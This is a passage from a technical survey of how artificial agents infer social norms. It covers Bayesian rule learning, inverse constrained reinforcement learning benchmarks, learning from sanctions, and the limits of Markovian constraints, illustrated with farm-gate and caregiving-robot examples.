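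The last row assumes that nobody was there to react. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, and that any step has a 1% chance of drawing a rebuke for an unrelated reason. If someone scolds the fourth walker, the scolding has a probability of about 0.98 with the norm and 0.01 without it, a factor of 98. Together with the factor of 0.1 for the violation, this raises the probability of the norm from 73% to 96%. A violation that someone punishes is therefore better evidence for the norm than another walker's compliance. If onlookers see the violation and do nothing, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

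The result also depends on what people would do without the norm. If the lane is the driest route and 90% of walkers would take it anyway, each walker on the lane multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and three of them raise the probability from 5% to 6.5%. Cranefield and colleagues give all routes equal weight for simplicity, but a learner that did so here would mistake a preference for the driest route for a norm.

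### A test with 1,932 candidates

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on simulated journeys across a map of 35 places. Their rules require or forbid one of three things: visiting a place at some point, going straight from one place to another, or visiting one place at any time after another. Filling in the places gave 1,932 candidate rules, according to Cranefield and Dhiman's *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021). Seven were the true norms, and the learner obeyed the 18 candidates with the highest odds.

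After observing 20 journeys by travellers who disregarded the norms 1% of the time, the learner complied with the true norms on 65% of its own journeys, and its rules allowed 96% of the journeys that the true norms permitted. When travellers ignored the norms entirely, so that the learner could infer them only from sanctions, the figures were 57% and 74%. The plan-recognition method scored zero on both measures from the fifth observation onwards, because it inferred so many norms that it ruled out every permissible journey.

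These conditions favoured the Bayesian learner because the simulated travellers chose their routes by the procedure it assumed, and the norms came from its rule language. Even so, about a third of its journeys broke a norm.

### Agents that plan around norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replace the equal weights with a model of agents that pursue their own interests. Their agents live in a simulated orchard, where eating an apple adds 1 point and every action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain, and more slowly as the nearby river becomes polluted. Each agent has a marked territory and a visible role as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

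The rules take two forms:

- A prohibition consists of a type of action and a fact about the state it leads to. For example, an agent must not move onto a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.
- An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

Combining a few such facts with different numerical thresholds gave 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, or 68 candidates in all.

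An agent normally plans to collect apples, counting a cost of 1 for each prohibition it would break. When an obligation is triggered, the agent stops collecting and plans the lowest-cost way to fulfil it, still counting these costs. If several obligations are active, it deals with them in the order they arose. Splitting the problem this way keeps planning manageable without an automaton or a product MDP. The drawback is that an agent collecting apples does not look ahead to obligations that its actions may trigger.

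The learner uses the same planner to predict what the other agents will do. For each candidate norm ν, it computes Q^ν(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s if ν is in force. It assumes that agents choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q^ν(s, a)), so that better actions are more likely but not certain.

Suppose an agent can make either of two moves, equally good except that one breaks a prohibition. The agent makes the permitted move with probability 0.5 without the norm and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 with it, so seeing that move multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.46. The learner gives every rule a prior of 5% and adopts those that reach 95%, which requires the odds to grow 361-fold. Sixteen such choices would be enough. Three agents acting for 300 steps provide 900 actions, though many have no bearing on a given rule.

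Assuming that everyone follows the same norms helps the learner. The behaviour of every agent then counts as evidence about the same rules, so three agents provide up to three times as much evidence as one. The learner also assumes that the others already know the norms, so it does not have to work out what each agent believes about them. This second assumption is wrong if the others are still learning.

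### One update per rule

The calculation so far covers one rule at a time, but any combination of the candidate rules might be in force. With *n* candidates there are 2ⁿ possible sets of norms, and an exact Bayesian learner would have to update the probability of every set. For 68 candidates, that is about 3 × 10²⁰ sets.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a mean-field approximation, which treats the probability of a set as the product of separate probabilities for each rule. The learner updates each rule as if it were the only one in force:

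P(ν | action) ∝ P(action | ν alone) × P(ν)

This takes 68 updates per observed action. The saving depends on treating the rules as independent, but rules often overlap. Suppose the list for the farm includes "never cross any field", also with a prior of 5%. The lane crosses no field, so three walkers on the lane fit either rule equally well. The table compares the exact calculation with separate updates.

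| After three walkers take the lane | Exact | Separate updates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two rules holds | 85% | 93% |
| The hayfield rule holds | 43% | 73% |
| Both rules hold | 2% | 53% |

In the exact calculation, either rule is enough to explain the walkers' behaviour, so there is little reason to believe in the other as well. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The exact probability of each rule never rises above about 51%, however many more walkers take the lane, whereas updating each rule separately pushes both probabilities towards 100%.

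Separate updates can also understate the evidence when norms act together. Suppose there are three routes, through the hayfield, through an orchard and along the lane, and the first two may each be forbidden by a norm that walkers always obey. A walker takes the lane with probability 1/3 if neither norm exists, 1/2 if one does and 1 if both do. Seeing someone take the lane should therefore raise the odds of both norms over neither by a factor of 3, but two separate updates of 1.5 raise them by only 2.25.

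### What the learner learned

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, who were certain of five norms. The learner acquired most of the five within 300 steps, but at the end it gave an average probability of only 0.4 to the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner with apples to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

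The learner also adopted many rules that nobody held. A quarter of the way through an episode, it had found 25% of the norms, and 47% of its rules were genuine. By the end, it had found 83% of the norms, but only 32% of its rules were genuine. These averages imply that it finished with about 13 rules, roughly nine of which nobody held. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6% of the learner's rules were genuine.

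Some of these errors are harmless. A cleaner who must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted must also do so when it is more than 40% polluted, so the second rule is redundant. Other errors could cause problems later. The learner often inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept pollution below that level and the learner never saw agents move in a dirtier river. If the river became that dirty, a learner that obeyed this rule would stand still instead of helping to clean it.

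Superfluous rules can also turn into real norms when learners imitate one another. In another experiment, three learners started with no norms and came to share some, many of them pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Useful norms were sometimes lost. When newcomers replaced agents that died, prohibitions survived even if agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. A newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from. The agents also redrew the set of norms they followed every ten steps, and often abandoned an obligation before fulfilling it.

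### Three hundred steps against millions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the "millions of steps" that they say model-free learning needs. A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, without using a model to predict the consequences of its actions. For the comparison, they cite Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, which involves a different and harder task.

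In that study, 24 agents, each with its own neural network, had to discover the rules of their world by trial and error. They ate berries of five colours and could replant a bush in another colour. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour, so everyone gained if the group settled on one, but agents preferred different colours. They had no established norm to infer, so they had to create a convention together, sometimes against their own tastes, while also learning how to act.

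The Bayesian learner began with much more knowledge:

- a list of 68 rules that included all five of the norms in use
- a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard responds to actions
- the other agents' rewards and their method of planning
- a full view of the state and of everyone's actions

The list alone accounts for a large part of the difference. With 68 independent rules, each with a prior probability of 5%, the learner's initial uncertainty is about 20 bits, the same as for 20 coin tosses. A network that learns to act from its own observations has no such list.

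The comparison also measures only how much experience each learner needs, not how much computing time. The symbolic learner has to plan from the other agents' point of view under each candidate norm, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that its running time is greater. Their result shows that a learner given an accurate model and a good list of candidate norms needs very little observation, but not that symbolic learning would be faster than model-free learning if both started with the same knowledge.

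### Do people reason this way?

A model may work well on simulated agents that plan exactly as it assumes and still be a poor account of how people infer norms. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) tested a similar idea on 200 people in the United States. The participants read about a diner who could return a tray or leave it, and a pedestrian who could drop litter or keep it. They then learned that the person had left the tray or dropped the litter in front of an observer, who could object or say nothing.

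Some participants estimated how likely the norm was, how likely the people in the story were to want each outcome, and how those people would act with or without the norm. Tan and Ong combined these estimates using Bayes' rule and compared the results with what other participants said they would conclude after seeing each action. In the best model, norms influence both what people want and what they do. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.939 with the participants' average judgements. A model in which norms affect only actions reached 0.931, and one in which they work only through desires reached 0.905.

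The participants' beliefs also moved in the same direction as in the hayfield example. One violation made the norm seem less likely, and a later objection from the observer made it seem more likely again.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A model with desires but no norms scored 0.772 in the littering scenario but 0.944 in the tray scenario, the same as the model that performed best overall. Only the littering scenario therefore gives good reason to think norms are needed to explain the answers. The norms were also familiar, and many participants were sure of them before anyone acted. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the study in a setting so strange that people have no idea what the norms might be, which would be closer to a newcomer's position.

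### When nobody supplies the list

A fixed list of candidate norms avoids a difficult search problem. Dell'Anna and colleagues let the learner choose any set of states as a norm's condition, any set as its forbidden or required states, and any set as its deadline. If the traces contain 20 distinct states, there are 2⁶⁰ possible prohibitions, or more than 10¹⁸. Checking one against a trace is quick, but finding one that separates the good traces from the bad is NP-complete, even though the answer is a single norm.

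They prove this by turning 3SAT, a standard hard puzzle, into a norm-learning problem. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that at least one of the three settings listed in each clause holds. In the version for prohibitions, each variable becomes a "true" state and a "false" state, and the labelled traces force the learner to put exactly one of the two in the deadline. Each clause becomes a good trace that starts with the condition, passes through the states for the clause's three settings and ends with the forbidden state. The trace complies only if at least one of those three states is in the deadline, so a learner that finds the right deadline has also solved the puzzle. Making the smallest change that corrects an existing prohibition is also NP-complete.

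One response is to skip most of the possibilities. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) start from an existing norm, such as one that forbids cars entering the second kilometre of a highway from exceeding 70 km/h until they reach the seventh. They cap the number of combinations of facts that the learner tries when revising the norm. This cap makes the running time polynomial, but the learner may miss the best revision or find no improvement. In a traffic simulator, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals at separating good journeys from bad ones, judged by emissions and travel time.

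Inductive logic programming also depends on limiting the search. It looks for "if … then" rules that, together with background facts, account for a set of examples. In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (2011), Corapi, Russo and colleagues used it to repair the rules of a file-sharing system in which most users must share something before they can download again. The examples were use cases, in which a designer described a sequence of events and stated which should count as violations. The program corrected a mistyped variable, exempted privileged users and added a missing rule about misuse in 23 seconds. The problem was small, with six rules to revise and one use case of seven events.

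Corapi and colleagues report that computing time grows with the number of rules, time steps and errors, and particularly with the range of rules the designer lets the program consider. They do not measure how fast it grows. A designer who widens the range to avoid missing the right rule therefore makes the program take longer to run.

Cranefield and Dhiman removed the list but kept the Bayesian approach. They wrote a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms, and attached a probability to each choice in it so that short, general norms start out more likely. Their program starts with a random norm, repeatedly replaces a random part of it, and tends to keep changes that make the norm more probable given the observations.

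They tested it on a simulated robot that moves coloured blocks between three zones. The norm required the robot to put a block in zone 2 if it had just put a red one in zone 1, with an exception that allowed square blocks in zone 3. The norm that the program rated most probable was the true one or an equivalent, as long as the robot disregarded the norm in no more than 25% of its tasks. But the program's ten parallel searches did not converge on the same distribution of norms, so their results do not reliably indicate how confident the learner should be. On the earlier travel problem, the program performed about as well as the method with the fixed list when disregard was rare, and somewhat worse when it was common.

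Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the prior over norms. NormGym has the model do the whole inference and report its best hypothesis and confidence at every step, but no rule specifies how the evidence should affect that confidence. With the sanctioning rates assumed by Cranefield and colleagues, a Bayesian learner would have rejected the keep-your-distance rule after only a few unpunished counterexamples, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept it.

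### Norms that these languages cannot express

Small rule languages also exclude some ordinary norms about time. The six rule types of Cranefield and colleagues have no deadlines, so they can only require walkers to close the gate at some point after opening it. This is equivalent to the gate norm only if the record ends when the walker leaves. They also cannot express "do not enter the hayfield until you have paid the farmer".

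In the orchard language, an obligation ends after a fixed number of steps, and a prohibition depends only on the current action and its result. The language can express "close the gate within 20 steps" but not "close it before you leave". A walker who stays for an hour with the gate open breaks the first rule but not the second.

The conditional norms of Dell'Anna and colleagues can express the gate norm, because an event can serve as the deadline. But each norm covers only one triggering state followed by one other state, so it cannot depend on a count or a longer sequence. It cannot express "open the gate no more than once per visit", because any norm that forbids the second opening also forbids something in a visit with only one opening. It also cannot express a rule that applies only after two events in a particular order, such as a ban on entering the barn after touching a sick animal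 and then a healthy one.

A designer can work around these limits by adding facts about the past to the state. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did this for the duty to pay. Their list contains rules that apply when "the number of steps you haven't paid anyone" exceeds 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. As in Kasenberg's rent example, this works only if the designer knows in advance what to record.

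## The case for neural networks

The symbolic learners described so far can find only norms that fit the propositions, candidate rules or grammar that a designer has supplied. A neural network needs none of these. Its input can be many continuous numbers describing a situation, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, and its output is a score for how acceptable an action is. The network can learn from trial runs in a simulator without knowing the transition probabilities, and the computation needed to train it does not depend on how many formulas a language contains. Much of this research belongs to ICRL, which infers constraints from demonstrations when the reward is known.

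### Constraint inference in small worlds

ICRL grew out of a method for finite MDPs that used no networks. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that agents usually, but not always, choose the more rewarding route. In a deterministic world, the probability of a trajectory τ that obeys the constraints is

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z

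and any other trajectory has probability zero. Here r(τ) is the total reward, β measures how closely the agent pursues it, and Z is the sum of exp(β r) over all permitted trajectories. A new constraint removes trajectories from Z and so makes each of the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint rules out what the agent would probably have done otherwise, without ruling out anything it did.

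Suppose four routes lead from the farm gate to the village. Walking straight across the hayfield takes 2 minutes, along the hedge inside the field 3, by the lane 4 and around the pond 9. The reward for each route is minus the number of minutes it takes. Every walker takes the lane. With β = 1, the candidate constraints compare as follows.

| Forbidden | Probability that a walker takes the lane |
|---|---|
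| Nothing | 9% |
| The middle of the hayfield | 27% |
| The whole hayfield | 99.3% |
| The hayfield and the pond path | 100% |

The last row shows a flaw in the criterion, since forbidding everything that nobody did always gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed behaviour match. Banning the hayfield lowers it by 2.4. Banning the pond path as well lowers it by only a further 0.007, far below the threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, so the learner would ban only the hayfield. Finding the best combination of several constraints is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

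In a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the learner recovered constraints on a feature, an action and several states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner located the obstacle but also marked three squares that were free.

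The method scales poorly because it enumerates states. For each state, the program tracks the share of trajectories that have already visited each of the others, so its table grows with the square of the number of states. The 9-by-9 grid needs about 7,500 entries. The farm with 20,000 states would need 400 million, and the program recomputes them at every time step. A continuous world has infinitely many states, and dividing 18 variables into ten intervals each would still produce 10¹⁸. The program also needs the transition probabilities, and it can never learn a constraint that even one demonstration breaks.

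### How inverse constrained reinforcement learning works

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) kept the likelihood but replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network. The network takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns a score ζ_θ(s, a) between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted), where θ stands for its weights. The score of a trajectory, ζ_θ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings it close to 0. A long trajectory can also score low without any forbidden step, since 1,000 steps that each score 0.999 give a product of only 0.37.

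Training looks for the weights that maximise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log ζ_θ(τᵢ)] − log ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ_θ(τ) dτ

- β r(τᵢ) is the reward of the *i*-th of N demonstrations. It does not depend on θ, so it has no effect on what the network learns.
- log ζ_θ(τᵢ) is 0 if the network permits every step of the demonstration, and strongly negative if it forbids one. This term keeps the network from forbidding what the experts did.
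- The integral replaces Z. It covers all possible trajectories and weights each by its score. Because of the minus sign, the objective rises when the network forbids trajectories that would have earned a high reward.

Nobody can compute this integral for a robot, but improving the weights requires only the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Samples are enough to estimate it:

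∇L(θ) = average of ∇ log ζ_θ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ_θ over the current policy's trajectories

The current policy pursues the known reward under the network's current scores. The learner therefore alternates between training a policy and adjusting the network. It records what the trained policy does, then raises the scores where the experts go and lowers them where the policy goes. The two changes cancel where both go.

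In the farm example, the network initially permits everything, and the first policy goes straight across the hayfield. No walker does that, so the update lowers the scores there. The next policy follows the hedge, and the update lowers the scores there too. The third policy takes the lane, as the walkers do, so no further correction is needed.

Training the policy is a constrained problem in its own right. The program solves it by maximising the following expression over policies π while minimising it over λ ≥ 0:

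J(π) + (1/β) H(π) − λ (E[1 − ζ_θ(τ)] − α)

J is the expected reward, and α is the amount of violation the program allows. The multiplier λ sets the penalty for violations, rising while the policy's violations exceed α and falling while they stay below it. H is the entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. Including it makes the policy match the noisy agents assumed in the likelihood. In the published experiments, though, the entropy term had zero weight, so the theory describes the working program only approximately.

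Training policies takes most of the time, so Anwar and colleagues update the network up to ten times for each policy they train. The recorded trajectories then come from a slightly outdated policy. To correct for this, they give each step an importance weight equal to its new score divided by its old one. If the score for crossing the hayfield has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, each recorded crossing counts half, because an up-to-date policy would cross less often. These weights become unreliable as the scores change, so the program estimates how far the old and new policies have diverged and retrains early if the gap is too large.

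Another term, −δ Σ |1 − ζ_θ(τ)|, discourages the network from forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations. It lowers the objective whenever the network scores a demonstration or a sampled trajectory below 1. The constant δ sets how much evidence is needed for a prohibition.

### The original experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. HalfCheetah has two legs, 18 state variables and 6 action variables, while Ant has four legs, 113 state variables and 8 action variables. Both were rewarded for distance and could move backwards more easily, but the hidden constraint forbade going back past position −3. In a third environment, an agent was meant to drive laps around a track and collected points on certain tiles. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile, which earned more points than driving laps.

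The agents trained with ICRL matched the experts in all three environments. A plain classifier, trained to tell expert trajectories from unconstrained ones, did much worse. An imitation method that turns low scores into penalties on the reward did as well as ICRL until the researchers applied the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, a simple point that had to move in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the ICRL constraint, both reached expert level. The constraints from the other two methods prevented all violations but ruled out so much else that the robots earned less reward than robots with no constraint.

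This result partly answers Kasenberg's argument that formulas, unlike learned functions, carry over to new settings. But a moving point has no joints like Ant's, so for that test the researchers retrained the network on only the two horizontal coordinates. They chose the relevant variables, much as a designer chooses propositions for a symbolic learner.

### Robots and highway traffic

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on a wider set of tasks, including the original method, the penalty method and a variational version of their own. The variational version's network returns a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. The agent has to satisfy constraints drawn from that distribution, which makes the agent more cautious where there is little evidence. Each cell of the table gives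 the violation rate, followed by the average reward earned before any violation.

| Environment | State and action variables | Hidden rule | Original method | Variational method | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 18 and 6 | position ≥ −3 | 40%; 3,025 | 0%; 3,806 | 0%; 3,478 |
| Ant | 113 and 8 | position ≥ −3 | 0%; 8,546 | 2%; 13,670 | 0%; 7,214 |
| Pendulum | 4 and 1 | position ≥ −0.015 | 73%; 1.0 | 39%; 6.6 | 100%; 0.9 |
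| Walker | 18 and 6 | position ≥ −3 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 | 0%; 28 |
| Swimmer | 10 and 2 | position ≤ 0.5 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 | 42%; 578 |
| Highway, speed | 76 and 2 | speed ≤ 40 m/s | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 | 14%; −19 |
| Highway, distance | 76 and 2 | gap ≥ 20 m | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 | 19%; −17 |

The number of variables does not explain which tasks were hard. Ant has the most variables and was nearly free of violations, while every method failed on the pendulum, which has four. The reward in the pendulum task is up to ten times as high on the left, and the boundary lies just inside that region, so a small error in the learned constraint is enough to cause a violation.

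The 40% for Half-Cheetah looks inconsistent with the original success on the same robot and the same rule. Part of the difference may come from how violations were counted. Anwar and colleagues reported violations per time step, so a robot that breaks the rule once in 1,000 steps scores 0.1%, whereas in the benchmark the whole episode counts as a violation.

The highway environments use recordings of traffic on German motorways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. The learner drives one car among others that follow their recorded paths, and receives features such as its own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. With the two likelihood-based methods, between a quarter and two fifths of drives broke the rule. The penalty method had fewer violations, but its car often ran off the road, which explains the negative rewards.

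Liu and colleagues set the limits themselves and trained an artificial expert to keep to them, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. They had to choose lenient limits. Speed limits of 30 or 35 m/s failed because many recordings start at higher speeds, and with a required gap of 40 or 60 metres, even an agent given the rule kept leaving the road. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, the 20-metre gap takes two thirds of a second to cover, a third of the usual two-second recommendation. The experiment shows how well a network recovers a threshold on one quantity in realistic traffic, but it does not show that a network can learn the norms of the road from people.

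The benchmark also tested the methods on Half-Cheetah demonstrations of which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. The original method performed best of the four compared, although its performance fell sharply at 80%. Scobee and Sastry's method would have discarded the constraint after a single violation. Moderate noise in the robots' movements reduced performance only slightly. When the highway expert obeyed both rules at once, violation rates stayed about the same, but the learner's rewards dropped considerably.

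### What training costs

One training run took two to four hours for a robot and ten to twelve for the highway, on 16 processors and a graphics card. Kasenberg and Scheutz's search took about nine hours in CleaningWorld, which has 77 states. The highway has 76 variables, most of them continuous. The comparison is rough, because the network ran on newer hardware, was given the reward and had to learn only a threshold, but a search that enumerates states could not have handled the highway.

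Liu and colleagues give the running time as O(KL(M + N)/B), where K is the number of learning rounds, L the maximum number of steps in a trajectory, M the number of simulated episodes used to train the policy, N the number of recorded trajectories and B the batch size. The number of states and the number of possible rules are not in this expression, but both can still affect the running time indirectly, because a harder task needs more rounds and episodes, and nobody can calculate in advance how many.

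The method needs a moderate number of demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues used one of 200 steps for the track, ten of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 of 500 steps for Ant. The method also needs simulated experience, which requires a simulator where a half-trained agent can break the norm repeatedly without consequences. "No known dynamics" means only that nobody has to write down the transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues give learning from recorded data alone as a goal for later work, because even a simulator is hard to build for some systems, such as industrial plants.

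Tuning adds work. Ant needed a policy learning rate one-tenth of HalfCheetah's, a different starting value for λ and a larger constraint network. A designer also has to set δ and the limits for early retraining without knowing the true norm to check the result against.

### Why different constraints fit the same behaviour

If walkers always take the lane to the village, their behaviour is consistent with a ban on the hayfield, a ban on the hayfield and the pond path, or a ban on everything except the lane. A ban on entering the barn, which lies on no route to the village, would not change the likelihood of this behaviour. As in CleaningWorld, more recordings of the same behaviour cannot show which bans are in force. This problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, affects networks at least as much as symbolic learners, since a network can represent far more constraints.

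In the benchmark's 7 by 7 grid worlds, most methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the areas they marked as forbidden differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. Regularisation had only a limited effect. A low violation rate in the training environment is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the right norm.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy as preferring the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. This is sensible when needless prohibitions are the main worry, but it can also permit too much. A ban on a narrow strip across the hayfield would explain the walkers' detour just as well as a ban on the whole field would, and an agent that learned only the smaller ban would trespass on the rest of the field.

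Observing several tasks provides evidence that regularisation cannot. If other people pass the pond on their way from the farm to the mill, the pond path is clearly permitted. If people walking to the chapel also go around the hayfield, even though cutting across a different corner of it would save them time, the ban probably covers the whole field. Each task *k* has its own reward and policy, but all tasks share one constraint network, and the learner maximises the sum of their objectives, Σₖ Lₖ(θ). The survey lists a multi-task method of this kind by Kim and colleagues from 2023. However, the learner must train one policy per task in every round, and the approach fails if the groups follow different norms.

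The survey also explains why a learner should learn constraints instead of adding a penalty to the reward. Suppose the short route earns 10 and the detour 9, and experts take the detour. Either a penalty of 1.5 on the short route or a ban on it reproduces this choice. In a new place where the detour earns only 8, the short route is worth 8.5 after the penalty, so an agent that learned the penalty takes the short route, while an agent that learned the ban still takes the detour. Which agent is right depends on the norm. A ban suits trespassing better than it suits a rule that people would break in an emergency.

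Other work in the survey removes assumptions of the 2021 method. That method's likelihood is exact only in deterministic worlds, so later versions use a different form of entropy to handle chance events. Some methods estimate how confident the learner should be when demonstrations are few, and others infer the reward and the constraint together or allow several agents. The basic update pushes scores up and down at once wherever experts and policy overlap, which can mark safe states as forbidden. Peng and Billard address this by first identifying the states that are reliably forbidden and training the network on those. Hugessen and colleagues dropped the constrained problem and learned a single corrected reward by ordinary IRL. This made training more stable, but the result is harder to carry over to new environments, for the reason shown in the penalty example.

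### Learning from public sanctions

ICRL learns from compliance, but networks can also learn from disapproval, as in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021). Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan cite this paper and the earlier berry-planting study when they write that their Bayesian learner needs "orders of magnitude" less experience than model-free learning.

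The main experiment uses a variant of that berry game with 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Agents can fire a beam at one another. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

Each agent has two networks. One is a classifier that takes the image an agent saw when it had someone in range and predicts whether that agent fired. It trains on a public record of all such moments, so every agent learns from everyone's sanctions. The other network chooses actions. It receives a bonus for firing when the classifier predicts that the group would fire, and a penalty twice as large for firing when the classifier predicts that the group would not. Agents thus learn to enforce the norm they infer, and they learn to comply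 with it from being hit by the beam.

In 20 runs, the share of the leading colour rose above half on average, and groups with the classifier earned more than groups without it. Agents punished about as often in both cases, so the gain came from a change in whom they punished. Some groups settled on a bad norm, planting blue, which no agent preferred, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves.

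The classifier trained for 50 million steps. The published plots of planting behaviour cover 450 million steps, 1.5 million times as many as the Bayesian learner's 300. As in the earlier berry game, these steps also included learning to act, here from images of 88 by 88 pixels, and creating the norm. The classifier became accurate early in training, which suggests that learning to recognise disapproved behaviour took a small share of the steps.

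When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. One explanation they offer is that violations disappear from the record once everyone complies, so the network loses its ability to classify them. Freezing the classifier prevented the decline, but a frozen classifier cannot adapt if the norm changes. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed themselves still did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with access to the public record.

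The designers also helped the system by making past actions visible in the image, just as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan added a count of steps since the last payment to their list. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so one image is enough to identify a free rider. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can learn only norms with a visible cue, and suggest giving it short video clips instead of single images.

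### Can anyone read the result?

A supervisor cannot find "do not cross the hayfield" in the weights of a constraint network, so the objections Scheutz's group raised to learned rewards apply here too. The machine has no rule to cite, and nobody can correct the norm by editing a line.

Defenders can point out that a constraint network is at least easier to inspect than a reward function. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, designers can define the network's score as the probability that an action is safe in a given state. Each score then has a meaning on its own, whereas a single number from a reward function means little without all the others. A supervisor can therefore check whether the network permits an action in a given situation. A supervisor can also plot the score against one variable at a time. The benchmark does this for the robots' positions, where a good constraint shows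 up as a step at the true boundary. But its creators knew which variables to plot. A supervisor who does not know the norm would have to try them all, and would still miss a rule that depends on a combination of variables.

Testing a machine's behaviour cannot fully replace reading its rule. In the grid worlds, some agents behaved like experts but had the wrong constraint, and the error was visible only in a picture of the constraint. Drawing that picture is easy with 49 cells but impossible with 113 variables.

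A more fundamental reply is that some norms do not take the form of sentences. Köster and colleagues use David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who find a common rhythm by trial and error without needing a shared language. If the wind changes, they have to practise again, because neither has a rule for working out the new stroke. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, who favour explicit rules, accept that practices and rituals may be better represented as habits or skills, but add that people would find it hard to combine, communicate and argue about norms without a language-like structure. It therefore matters less that a network is unreadable when the norm is a rowing rhythm than when it is a duty to pay, because a person who was not paid will want to know which rule the machine was following.

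## Whether norms require memory of the past

Anwar and colleagues say that ICRL learns "arbitrary Markovian constraints", and the standard formulation that Liu and colleagues survey also uses Markovian costs. Supporters of temporal logic object that such constraints cannot represent norms whose requirements depend on earlier events.

The norm of leaving a gate as you found it requires memory of the past. A walker who opened the gate and another who found it open can leave the farm in the same state, but only the first has broken the norm. A Markovian constraint ignores how that state came about, so it must misclassify one of them.

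Adding up costs over a whole visit solves only part of the problem. Suppose opening the gate costs 1, leaving it open costs 1, and the limit for a visit is 1. The first walker reaches 2 and breaks the limit, while the second stays within it, as does anyone who opens the gate once and closes it. But a walker who opens and closes the gate twice also reaches 2, although she has done nothing wrong. Lowering the cost of opening only raises the number of times she can open the gate within the limit, and closing it cannot offset that cost, because costs in this formulation cannot be negative.

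### The caregiving robot

Kasenberg and colleagues made the argument with an example about consent. A robot looks after a patient and chooses at every step between *care* and *nocare*. At each step there is a 10% chance that the patient signals consent and a 10% chance that the patient withdraws it. Between signals, the patient's wishes stay the same. The state records three facts: whether the robot gave care at the previous step (*careGiven*), whether the patient is signalling consent now (*consentGiven*) and whether the patient is withdrawing it now (*consentWithdrawn*). With ∧ for "and", the norm is

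G((*consentGiven* → ((X *careGiven*) U *consentWithdrawn*)) ∧ (*consentWithdrawn* → ((¬X *careGiven*) U *consentGiven*)))

The robot must give care from when the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent, and must then give none until the patient consents again. Here are two histories that lead to the same state.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, signal | consent | withdrawal |
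| Step 1, robot's action | *care* | *care*, by mistake |
| Step 2, state | no signal, *careGiven* true | no signal, *careGiven* true |
| Step 2, right action | *care* | *nocare* |

If a norm requires different actions after two histories that end in the same state, a policy that depends only on the present state will go wrong after at least one of them. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a Markovian reward, and every MDP with such a reward has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state.

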